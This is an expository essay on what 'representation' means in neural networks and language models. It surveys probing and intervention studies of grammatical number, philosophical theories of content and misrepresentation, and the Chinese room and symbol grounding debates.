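Poldrack illustrates this with a greyscale photograph of a cat called Coco. The computer stores it as a grid of about 1.5 million numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. This format is convenient for calculating the photograph's average brightness. To find the objects in it, a program would do better with a list of the places where brightness changes sharply, since those are often the edges of objects. The best format for detecting a cat would give the probability of a cat at each location. A deep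 network learns from examples how to convert the image through a series of such formats.

In a widely used definition from their 2013 review *Representation Learning*, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent say that a good representation makes it easier to extract useful information when building a classifier or other predictor. They add that in probabilistic models, a good representation often captures the underlying factors that explain the data. For a photograph, these might include the shape of the object and the direction of the light. This addition comes closer to what philosophers mean by representation than convenience for building predictors does, because it mentions causes outside the system, but it doesn't explain what makes a particular state stand for one of those causes.

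The improvement from one layer to the next cannot come from new information about the input. Let x be the input, y the correct answer and r an internal state that the network computes from x alone. Then

I(r; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A state is sufficient for the task if the two sides are equal, so that nothing relevant has been lost. It is minimal if it also carries no information that the task does not require. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describe this ideal and explain what the layers contribute instead. The signals leaving a person's retina already contain information about which object is in view, but other parts of the brain can't use it without a lot of further processing. Later stages put the same information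 into a form that a simple mechanism can read.

Whether information is usable therefore depends on the user. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone who has the key. Whether information is useful also depends on the task. Knowing the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find its way through, but it could help the rat climb out.

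It can be hard to tell in advance which properties will make a representation good. Many researchers hoped that "disentangled" representations, which roughly keep properties such as shape and colour separate, would help networks cope better with new combinations of familiar things. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by Montero and others in which greater disentanglement did not necessarily help. Engineers can settle such questions by measuring performance, without deciding what any of the internal states are about.

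### Content and error

In the loosest sense that Baker and colleagues identify, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. They report that this sense is fairly common in machine learning. Under it, any function of the data represents the data unless it gives the same result for every input. A person's heart rate would also represent how excited they are.

On this loose notion of representation, nothing can be a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching their eyes. When this person reaches for a cup on the right, their hand goes to the left. A natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet it carries as much information about the cup as anyone else's, because each position of the cup still produces its own pattern of activity. Measuring information alone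 would therefore not reveal the mistake.

The loose notion also allows a state to represent too many things at once. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Such a neuron carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of visual texture, so by this standard it represents all three.

Baker and colleagues also describe two stricter notions of representation. Under one, a state must contain information in a form the system could use. Under the other, it must actually affect what the system does. At a 2024 conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, they asked visitors to their poster which notion they had in mind when thinking about representation and which they relied on when publishing. Some visitors thought in terms of a stricter notion than they used in print, and nobody did the reverse.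 The poll was informal and small, but it fits the idea that researchers often leave the harder questions out of their papers because an experiment can more easily support a weaker claim, rather than because they haven't thought of those questions. Culcu (2025) writes more bluntly in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that the philosophical assumptions behind the internal structures of machine learning models "remain largely unexamined".

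Poldrack argues that the states neuroscientists and computer scientists call representations are also representations in the philosophical sense, at least on some philosophers' accounts. With 256 possible shades for each pixel, the number of possible pictures the size of Coco's photograph is 256 multiplied by itself about 1.5 million times, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. No system could memorise the right response to each, so a network that recognises cats in photographs it has never seen must have internal states that reflect some of the structure of the world, such as the fact that objects have edges.

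This makes it very likely that successful networks contain richly structured information about what they deal with. But it does not show what any given state is about, and Poldrack's own account of the brain illustrates the difficulty. In 1997 researchers named a region of the brain the fusiform face area because it responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. Two years later, Isabel Gauthier and colleagues reported that it also became active when car experts looked at cars and birdwatchers looked at birds. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, so the region's activity might have been about expert recognition. Statistical methods can help separate two such explanations, but as Poldrack acknowledges, they compare only the explanations researchers have thought to include.

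### Features in the network and features in the world

In traditional machine learning, a feature is a measurement that someone chooses to give a program, such as the day's rainfall. People use the word for both the rain and the number that records it. This rarely causes confusion, because whoever chose the feature knows how the two correspond. The ambiguity matters more in deep networks, which develop their own features. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the online forum LessWrong, collects examples of it from two influential papers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

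Some computer scientists use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for the things a network responds to. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights". Weights connect parts of a network, so features here must be parts of a network. But elsewhere in the paper they described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things a neuron might respond to, such as the colour red or a curve that faces left, but they also called features "directions". These directions belong to the network. If we think of a list of its activations as a position in a space with many dimensions, a direction is one way the list can change.

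The LessWrong post recommends distinguishing a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what the network represents. For example, a researcher could investigate whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things by showing it fluffy cushions and hairless dogs. The vehicle is the layer or group of neurons that does the representing, and finding it requires searching the activations.

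Using one word for both can hide a gap in an argument. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that becomes active when the network is given photographs of dogs, and calls it the dog feature. The researcher might then conclude that the network has a dog feature and so represents dogs. But the experiment showed only that the direction's activity correlates with photographs of dogs, and the rest of the conclusion came from the name. McDermott's advice about naming routines applies here. A researcher who called it direction 212 would have to show that it responds to dogs and not simply to fur.

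Many interpretability researchers run such checks, so the ambiguity does not discredit their results. One reader of the post replied that the word "feature" may have a worse ambiguity. Some researchers identify features by statistical patterns in the activations, and others by their effect on the network's whole computation. That difference would remain even if everyone agreed to use "feature" only for parts of a network.

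### Whether AI has its own concept of representation

The philosophers Nina Poth and Annika Schuster (2026) argue that AI's concept of representation is fundamentally different from those of cognitive science and scientific modelling. According to the summary of their paper in Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, it differs in its treatment of content, of the ability to misrepresent and of use. Their argument opposes the common assumption that the representations in modern AI are of the same kind as those in either field.

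A machine learning researcher who calls the output of a network's sixth layer "a representation of the input" often doesn't say what would make that output mistaken. In engineering and psychology, a representation can be wrong. An engineer builds a scale model of a bridge to learn about the bridge, and the model misrepresents the bridge if it has the wrong number of supports. Psychologists explain why a rat turns left by saying that it represents the food as being on the left, and if the food is on the right, the same representation explains the rat's mistake.

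Usage is not very uniform in the other fields either. Artiga and Martínez (2025) write in their *Editors' introduction* that there is "nothing close to a consensus" on what representation is in cognitive science and AI. According to The Transmitter's *Clarifying the fuzzy concept of representation in neuroscience and beyond*, people use the word for anything from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a true model of the world that works offline. Baker and colleagues find the loose notion in some neuroscience and the strictest one in recent interpretability research, where researchers increasingly test whether changing an internal state changes a model's output. How strictly researchers use the word seems to vary within each field as well as between fields, though Poth and Schuster may well be right about the most common usage in AI.

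A computer scientist could accept everything Poth and Schuster say and reply that the looser notion is all engineering needs. When developers take a network trained for one task and train it further for another, they need it to contain the right information in a usable form. It doesn't matter to them what the information was for in the original network, or whether a philosopher would call it a representation. Landau and Keren, who criticise some uses of the word, agree that the engineering notion is well motivated and was largely sufficient in practice until recently.

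They think it is no longer enough when researchers draw conclusions about reality from it. Their main example is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. Researchers can compare two networks by measuring how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs in a set, then checking how well the two sets of similarities match. Huh and colleagues found that vision models and language models match more closely as they get larger. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

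Landau and Keren object that matching similarities show only that two networks organise information in similar ways. The similarities do not show what the networks' states are about, so they cannot show that the states represent reality itself. Landau and Keren allow that the hypothesis can be read more modestly, as claiming only that the networks arrive at similar statistical models of whatever produces their data, and their objection doesn't count against that reading.

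Landau and Keren describe a follow-up study by Gröger and colleagues that found a different fault. Activations in larger networks are more likely to match by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, although some more local similarities remained. Landau and Keren suggest that the philosophical problem may therefore have practical consequences. But Gröger and colleagues used statistics to find the fault, without a theory of content. Even if all of the original match had survived their correction, it would still have been unclear what the matching states were about.

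Repairing a system is a better example of a practical task that requires more than the loose notion of representation. Baker and colleagues consider a robot hand that closes on empty air as though an object were there. To fix the robot, an engineer has to find the internal state that caused this. That state may carry information about the light in the room or a fault in the camera, but the engineer treats it as a mistake about an object. Calling it a mistake assumes some view of what the state was supposed to be about.

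## What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers have proposed different theories of what makes an internal state, such as the one behind the robot hand's mistake, represent an object. Under most of them, a state represents an object only if it carries information about the object, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and turned them into tests for language models. Harding divides a model in two at some layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of activations, and the later layers turn those activations into an output. The activations represent a property of the input, such as whether its subject is singular or plural, if they carry information about that property, if the system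 uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory and expects philosophers to disagree about the details.

Grammatical number is a convenient test case because English speakers agree on most of the right answers. Suppose a model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet". It gets the agreement right if

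P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

In "the keys to the cabinet are", "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun that could lead a model to choose the wrong verb form. A model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern models usually choose the correct form in such sentences, so something in them must track that "keys" is plural. Grammatical number is a property of words, since "scissors" takes "are" even when it refers to one object. A model could therefore represent grammatical number without representing anything outside language.

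### Carrying information

Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. Others require only that the state make p more probable.

Researchers look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the network's activations. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, probed BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. For each word in a sentence, a given layer of BERT produces a vector r of 768 numbers. The probe computed

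P(singular | r) = σ(θ · r + b),

where training sets the vector θ and the number b, and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In sentences from Wikipedia, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about whether nouns and visible verbs were singular or plural, at every layer. When a verb was hidden, its position started with no information about number, because BERT receives the same placeholder for every hidden word. The information built up from layer to layer, and by the middle layers the probe could recover nearly all of it.

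A successful probe proves little on its own. Because the word "keys" is in the input, a sufficiently complex probe could learn for itself which nouns are plural. Even a simple probe may detect an encoding of grammatical number that the model never uses, which Lasri and colleagues call a spurious encoding.

### Using the information

To find out whether BERT relied on the encoding, Lasri and colleagues erased it. A probe's vector θ picks out a direction, and they removed from each activation vector the part that lay along it:

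r′ = r − θ(θ · r) / ‖θ‖².

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no probe of this kind could recover the grammatical number. Then they let BERT finish processing the sentence. Changing a model's activations to see whether its output changes as predicted is called an intervention. BERT became worse at choosing the verb, and its drop in accuracy closely matched the amount of lost information that later layers could not recover.

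Lasri and colleagues found that erasing directions from BERT's representations does not always make it less accurate. When they took the directions that encode grammatical number in verbs and erased them from nouns, accuracy hardly changed, and the same was true the other way round. BERT appears to encode number separately for nouns and verbs. The experiment also produced a clear case of information that a network contains but does not use. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read the number of both, yet erasing what it had found did little harm at the position of the hidden verb.

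The interventions also show roughly how the information travels. Erasing number from the subject noun hurt performance only in the first eight layers, and erasing it at the hidden verb hurt performance only after the ninth. Accuracy fell by only about 10% when Lasri and colleagues stopped the hidden verb from attending to the subject, but by up to 40% when they stopped every word from attending to it. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words in the sentence.

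Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, changed whether a language model chose singular or plural verbs by editing its activations. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small model, and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation vector down into a short list of components, or features. For a prompt such as "the men in the park", removing the plural features from the subject made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it choose plural ones. Singular features had less influence, and they suggest that the model marks nouns as plural and treats unmarked nouns as singular. They found much the same in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

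A researcher who trains a probe to sort nouns into singular and plural would probably miss this asymmetry, because the probe can only output one of those two labels, however the model represents number. The label "plural" can also be too broad. One of Pythia's features seemed to respond only to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Pythia also had more plural features active on nouns than affected its choice of verb, so some of them carried information it did not use for that choice.

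### The frog and the bee

A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past, mostly flies but sometimes bees. Each time, a certain brain state triggers its tongue. The state carries information about what is in front of the frog, and the frog uses it. If the state represents flies, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a bee. But the state correlates even better with the presence of a fly or a bee, and if that is what it represents, the frog was right. If correlation alone decides what a state represents, the state can never be wrong, which was also the trouble with the loosest notion of representation in machine learning. Dretske's strict definition also leaves no room for error, because a state that sometimes occurs when there is no fly does not carry the information that there is a fly.

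The bus company's records could be wrong because people had given them a purpose. Nobody designed the frog, so Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked for functions that don't depend on a designer. Dretske pointed to learning. A state may come to control an animal's behaviour because it indicates something useful, and it then has the function of indicating that thing even when it fails to. Millikan relied more on natural selection. The frog's ancestors survived because enough of the things they snapped at were food. The size and colour of those things mattered only because small dark things were often nutritious. On this view, the state that makes the frog snap represents food, and it misrepresents a bee that stings the frog instead of feeding it.

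Appealing to function explains how a representation can be wrong, but philosophers who agree about an animal's history can still disagree about when it is wrong. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Karen Neander thought that a toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects because their function is to respond to them. A bee is such an object, so on her account a toad that sees one represents it correctly, and any harm that follows is bad luck. Millikan's account implies that the toad has misrepresented the bee as food.

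Jerry Fodor tried to explain error without appealing to history. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras make people think of zebras. Zebras would still have this effect even if painted mules did not, so the thought is about zebras. This account is harder to apply to the frog. Flies and bees both trigger its tongue because they are small, dark and moving, and neither connection seems to depend on the other.

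Theories based on history also have an odd consequence. Suppose a random process happened to produce a file identical, number for number, to the weights of a trained language model. The two models would give the same answers to every question, but on a strict historical theory only the trained one would represent anything. A defender can accept this and point out that such a coincidence will never happen, but the theory still implies that examining a network could not by itself show whether it has representations.

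### When the verb comes out wrong

In a language model, training can play the role of natural selection. The training algorithm kept whatever reduced the model's prediction errors, and tracking whether the subject was singular or plural helped the model predict verbs. If the internal state that tracks this is set to singular after "The keys to the cabinet", it is wrong, even if "cabinet" reliably causes that setting. So when a model wrongly prefers "is" to "are", we should often find that this state has the wrong value.

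In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained probes to predict from the network's internal states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. When the network went on to give the right verb form the higher probability, probes on its upper layer were correct about 90% of the time, averaged over the words of the sentence. When it gave the wrong form the higher probability, they were correct only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

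In one set of sentences, an attractor came three words after the subject. When the network got these sentences wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance just after the attractor. If a state contains no information about number, a probe should still be right about half the time. A lower score suggests that the state tended to encode the wrong number, as a philosopher who believed in misrepresentation would expect. Giulianelli and colleagues instead took the result to mean that the information had disappeared. The test sets were small, some with little more than 50 sentences, so the evidence for misrepresentation is only tentative.

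Giulianelli and colleagues also used their probes to correct the network. After it had read the subject, they pushed its activations towards the correct grammatical number, and it became much better at choosing the verb form. Harding's tests include interventions of this kind. Erasing the information tests whether the system uses it. Changing it to a wrong value, or correcting a wrong one, tests whether the rest of the system treats the input as having whatever number the altered state now indicates.

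A model can give a wrong answer without having a wrong representation. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network that had to supply missing word endings in Basque. When it chose the wrong ending, its internal state still contained most of the information needed for the right one, so the fault probably lay in how the network used that information. A useful test of misrepresentation must distinguish errors in how a representation is used from errors in the representation itself.

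Two later works on language models leave error out of their lists of criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third condition redundant for its purposes, because its own test for use already checks whether a model's behaviour gets worse as its supposed beliefs become less accurate. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a list meant for detecting representations does not need to mention error. It also objects to Harding's tying representation to a particular task, because that makes claims about what a model represents less general. The disagreement over error seems to be mostly about what researchers have to check, since a state that represents the subject as plural could still be wrong even if nobody checked for errors separately.

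### Maps inside the system

The distances between towns on a map mirror the distances on the ground, and many philosophers think some mental representations work in a similar way. Their favourite example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains place cells. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. The pattern of connections among the cells therefore mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the rat can activate this network without moving and use it to find the shortest way to a goal.

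The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines this idea with the earlier conditions. On his theory, representations have a relation to the world that a system can exploit, which may be a correlation or a correspondence of structure. They also interact in internal processes, and these relations and processes together help the system perform a task. Natural selection and learning determine the tasks by preserving behaviour that has certain results.

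Structural correspondences are very easy to find. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that for a correspondence to count as representation, processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and success must depend on how closely these match the external ones. If neurons differed slightly in colour, the order of their hues might match some order among the things around a person, but nothing in the brain responds to the hue of neurons. Similarly, the distances between states of a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances between its own states, but the frog's success does not depend on how well they match the asteroids.

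"The keys to the cabinet" is of little help here, because a property with only two values has almost no structure to mirror, whereas colours have more. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues in which models trained on text produced similar activations for the names of similar colours. The match was modest but statistically significant. However, it could be a by-product of how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy", which also reflects how the colours are related. The models may therefore depend only on a correspondence with patterns in text.

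There is better evidence that models are sensitive to relations among their own states. Merullo and colleagues found that a model added a particular vector to its activations while answering "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to answer "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the vector cannot be the whole mechanism.

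Whether success depends on a match with the real world is harder to establish, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams determines the task from how developers trained the model. Pretraining rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Later training on people's ratings rewards answers because they are appropriate, so a model trained this way can have the task of answering correctly. Even then, the answers rewarded may not be true, since raters who hadn't heard about the move would still reward "Warsaw".

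Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match more closely either the real relation between countries and capitals or the way the names occur together in text, and seeing which change helps the model more. Australia and Nigeria would be good cases, because writers probably mention Sydney and Lagos with them more often than the capitals. In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted activations away from the values that fitted a city's true latitude and longitude, and two models became worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the rival correspondence with text, and they scored the answers for truth, although the models had learned only to predict text. Williams concludes that a model trained on text could represent things in the world, but that nobody has yet shown that one does. Other philosophers discuss the same issue as the "vector grounding problem".

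### Content as a convenience

Frances Egan thinks the search for a relation that fixes content is a mistake. She accepts that the vehicles of representation are real. But Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that she denies that any relation between a mental state and the world determines exactly what the state is about. In her view, talk of content is an "intentional gloss" that researchers add to their theories because it is useful.

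On Egan's view, a complete theory of how a model handles "The keys to the cabinet" would describe how activity along certain directions raises the probability of "are". We could add that this activity represents the subject as plural, which would help us relate the computation to English grammar, but we would not have discovered anything more about the network. We also would not have to choose between Millikan and Neander, because someone studying how frogs feed could say that the frog's state represents food, while someone studying the frog's eyes could say that it represents small, dark, moving things.

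*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends the opposite view, that content is sometimes part of the theory itself and can figure in causal explanations. The LSTM might seem to be such a case, because explaining why it chose the wrong verb requires mentioning both the number its state had and the number the subject had. But Egan can accept both facts, one about the network and the other about the sentence, and she would say that calling the mismatch a misrepresentation is a useful way of putting them together.

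### Do language models meet the conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them, without trying to settle which theory is right. Internal states must carry information, cause behaviour, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They rely on probes and interventions for the first two conditions, especially in Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello.

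Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence on reasoning includes a study by Musker and Pavlick, who gave GPT-4 short stories about improvised objects, such as a bundle of cloth tied to a stick. Like people, GPT-4 was less likely to call the object a mop if something in the story did not fit. Its answers also depended more on the object's shape and how someone used it than on what its maker intended. Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 has a causal model of mops, but Goldstein and Levinstein think other research on the inner workings of language models makes this more plausible. On structure, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After a few examples that matched names for shades of red with the numbers computers use for colours, it could do the same for shades of blue.

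In discussing selection, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with evolution. Mutations are random and changes to weights are not, but they argue that this difference doesn't affect whether the result has a function.

Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge evidence on the other side. Models that had learned "A is B" sometimes could not answer questions about "B is A", and models of about GPT-4o's quality failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. They also say that some of their conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

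The argument's main weakness is that the evidence for different conditions comes from different models and different internal states. If a theory requires a single state to meet several conditions, finding one state that mirrors the colours and another that affects the output does not satisfy it. Grammatical number comes closer than most examples to meeting this requirement, but the best erasure evidence comes from BERT, and the evidence linking mistakes to wrong internal values comes from an LSTM.

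Selection also leaves it unclear what some states are about. Solinsky and Pakhomov found features that seemed to mark a noun as plural and others that made the model produce a plural verb. The second kind looks more like an instruction than a description. The philosopher Zina Ward asks what makes such a state a representation of what to do, and not just a trigger. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Ward answers that the state must not be tied to one specific behaviour. A feature that could lead only to "are" would probably fail this test, while one that leads to "are", "do" or "have" in different sentences is a better candidate for a representation.

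### Representation or causal mediator

The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey (2026), writing about the brain, doubt that experiments of this kind require the word "representation". According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that researchers exaggerate how much they can explain and predict by positing neural representations, because they could do this equally well with "causal mediators", states through which one thing brings about another. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which would consider, for example, how higher-level computations use a state.

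The argument applies easily to "The keys to the cabinet". The plural subject causes a state in the network, and that state makes the network give "are" a higher probability than "is". Removing the state shrinks this difference, and changing the state changes the verb. The same would be true of a row of dominoes, where the middle ones carry the effect of the first to the last without being about anything.

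One reply is that the word "representation" helps researchers decide which cause of a neuron's response matters. A face affects a neuron through intermediate causes such as light, the retina and other neurons. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that neuroscientists justify concentrating on the face and ignoring the intermediate causes by saying that the neuron represents the face. This explains why the word is convenient, but Krakauer and Ramsey could reply that researchers are free to study whichever causes interest them without claiming that a neuron is about one of them.

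A better reply is to look at what happens in new cases. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) analyses computation in terms of causal abstraction, in which a simple causal account fits a complicated system if changes to one correspond to changes in the other. The paper argues that the role of representation is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. For subject-verb agreement, the simple account might be that the network finds the subject, registers its number and chooses a verb to match. Researchers could take the state that registers number from "The key to the cabinets", put it into "The keys to the cabinet" and predict that the model will now prefer "is". If the same swap works with nouns and verbs that nobody used to find the state, "the subject's number" describes the state better than a list of the words that have triggered it so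 far.

Krakauer and Ramsey can still call the state a mediator that varies with the subject's number. But if they add that training preserved it because it varied in this way, and that it sometimes has the wrong value, they have described what Dretske meant by a representation, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word. Their case against calling a state a representation is stronger when the state affects only one kind of output. If the state that helps choose "are" also helped the model choose "themselves" later in the sentence, or answer a question about whether there was more than one key, it would come closer to their higher standard. A rat that plans a route in advance probably comes closer still, because its brain uses the map when the rat isn't sensing the places on it.

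### What scientists mean by the word

Philosophers might hope to learn from neuroscientists and psychologists which of these theories fits scientific practice. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed all three groups and received 736 completed responses to more than 14,000 invitations. Each participant read accounts of four imaginary experiments in which part of a person's brain responded to pictures of faces or other things. They then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with six descriptions of the brain activity: that it represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them, and processed them.

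An overwhelming majority in each profession said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged particular cases, they preferred to say that the brain responded to pictures, processed them or carried information about them, rather than that it represented them. In the first experiment, their answers for "represents" clustered around "neither agree nor disagree" instead of splitting between agreement and disagreement.

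Favela and Machery varied the experiments to find out what affects people's willingness to speak of representation. It made very little difference whether a single neuron or a whole brain area responded. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but neuroscientists showed no clear effect. In the third experiment, some participants learned that a wider network used the area's activity to recognise faces. There was no evidence that this made them more willing to say "represents", although most philosophers regard such use as essential to representation.

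In the last experiment, a brain area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to say that the area had misrepresented the house, while philosophers were less reluctant. Elsewhere the professions differed very little. In the first experiment, the choice of description accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers, and the participant's profession accounted for about 0.3%.

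Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish a representation from a natural sign like smoke, but some of the answers have a simpler explanation. A philosopher who thinks a representation must be used and must be capable of error should not accept a response that merely correlates with faces, so "neither agree nor disagree" was a sensible answer in the first two experiments. One response to a house might also have been random noise. The answers in the third experiment are harder to explain this way, because participants who learned about the wider network had evidence that the response was used.

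In a podcast discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), Machery rejected another possibility, that neuroscientists say "represents" when they mean only "responds to". He said that neuroscientists do distinguish the two. The survey supports him, since participants gave the two descriptions quite different ratings.

If the concept of representation is imprecise, scientists could make it more precise or stop using it, and Favela and Machery discuss both options. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa (2026) prefer to leave the concept as it is in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*. Sprevak and Fallon report the pair's argument that the ambiguity gives neuroscientists a range of options when they build theories. Philosophers who insisted on one definition now would be choosing it before anyone knows what a successful explanation of cognition will look like. Favela and Machery themselves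 accept that biologists made progress on genes and viruses without defining them first.

The ambiguity of "representation" does more harm when a dispute depends on the word. When people think about a word's meaning, brain areas involved in movement and perception sometimes become active. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents concepts, while critics think it is incidental. Favela and Machery doubt that anyone can settle this without a clearer idea of what a representation is. But an experiment like the one on BERT could help even without a definition. If disrupting the activity made people worse at using the concept, and disrupting other areas did not, it would be hard to argue that the activity was incidental.

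## Whether a system trained on text can mean anything by its words

A language model can keep track of whether "keys" is plural without having any connection to actual keys. Long before language models existed, critics of AI argued that a system that handles only symbols can never connect words to the things they refer to.

Suppose someone asks Claude for the capital of Spain and it answers, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." We can ask whether Claude's sentence is about Madrid and is true. We can also ask whether Claude means anything by it or understands it. The answers may differ. If a railway station display shows "The 9.14 is delayed" and the train leaves on time, passengers will say the display was wrong, but nobody thinks it understands anything about trains. The Chinese room argument is about understanding, while much of the recent philosophical work is about whether a model's sentences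 have meaning.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle discussed programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers said the program understood the story.

Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook, which tells him how to match Chinese symbols by their shapes and which ones to pass out of the room. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he passes out answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

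1. The man in the room does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man does not come to understand Chinese by doing this.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The systems reply accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man couldn't tell whether the system understands Chinese, because the memorised program would give its answers in Chinese without affecting what he says in English. Searle thought it absurd that one man's head could contain a second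 understander, but he gave little other argument against the idea.

According to the robot reply, a program could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle thought this conceded his main point, since it makes understanding depend on more than handling symbols. He added that even if some of the symbols reaching the man came from a camera, and some that he passed out moved the robot's legs, the man would not know this and would only have more symbols to match.

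The brain simulator reply imagines a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If this program doesn't understand Chinese, there seems to be no good reason to say that the speaker does. Searle responded by replacing the rulebook in his Chinese room with water pipes connected like the neurons, and having the man open and close the valves. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies the brain's pattern of firing but lacks its power to cause understanding, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. However, he didn't identify the property of neurons that gives them this power, and a functionalist will say that this property is their pattern of firing.

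Searle later argued more generally that programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantics, and syntax alone is not enough for semantics. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland rejected the last premise in 1990. They imagined someone arguing that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves, because a man who waves a magnet in a dark room produces no light. He does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. The Churchlands thought the Chinese room might mislead us in the same way, since no man with a rulebook could come close to the scale and speed of a brain. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) also treats Searle's last premise as an empirical claim that may be false.

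### The dictionary and the octopus

Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every computer program, including one that learns from video or controls a robot. Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, is narrower. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), Harnad was asking how the symbols inside a machine could have a meaning that did not depend on people interpreting them, not whether the machine could understand.

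Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to further definitions. He assumed that a traditional AI program has access only to symbols and rules for manipulating them by shape, and that relations among symbols cannot determine what any of them is about. If so, at least some symbols need another kind of connection to the world. Harnad thought engineers could provide it by linking basic symbols to the senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes by sight could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

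Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that sensors are enough. Linking the word "horse" to an image connects one representation with another, and we would still have to explain what makes the image represent a horse. They also note that language models compute with vectors rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. But a vector derived from text seems no more connected to horses than a symbol is, so they call the modern version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem.

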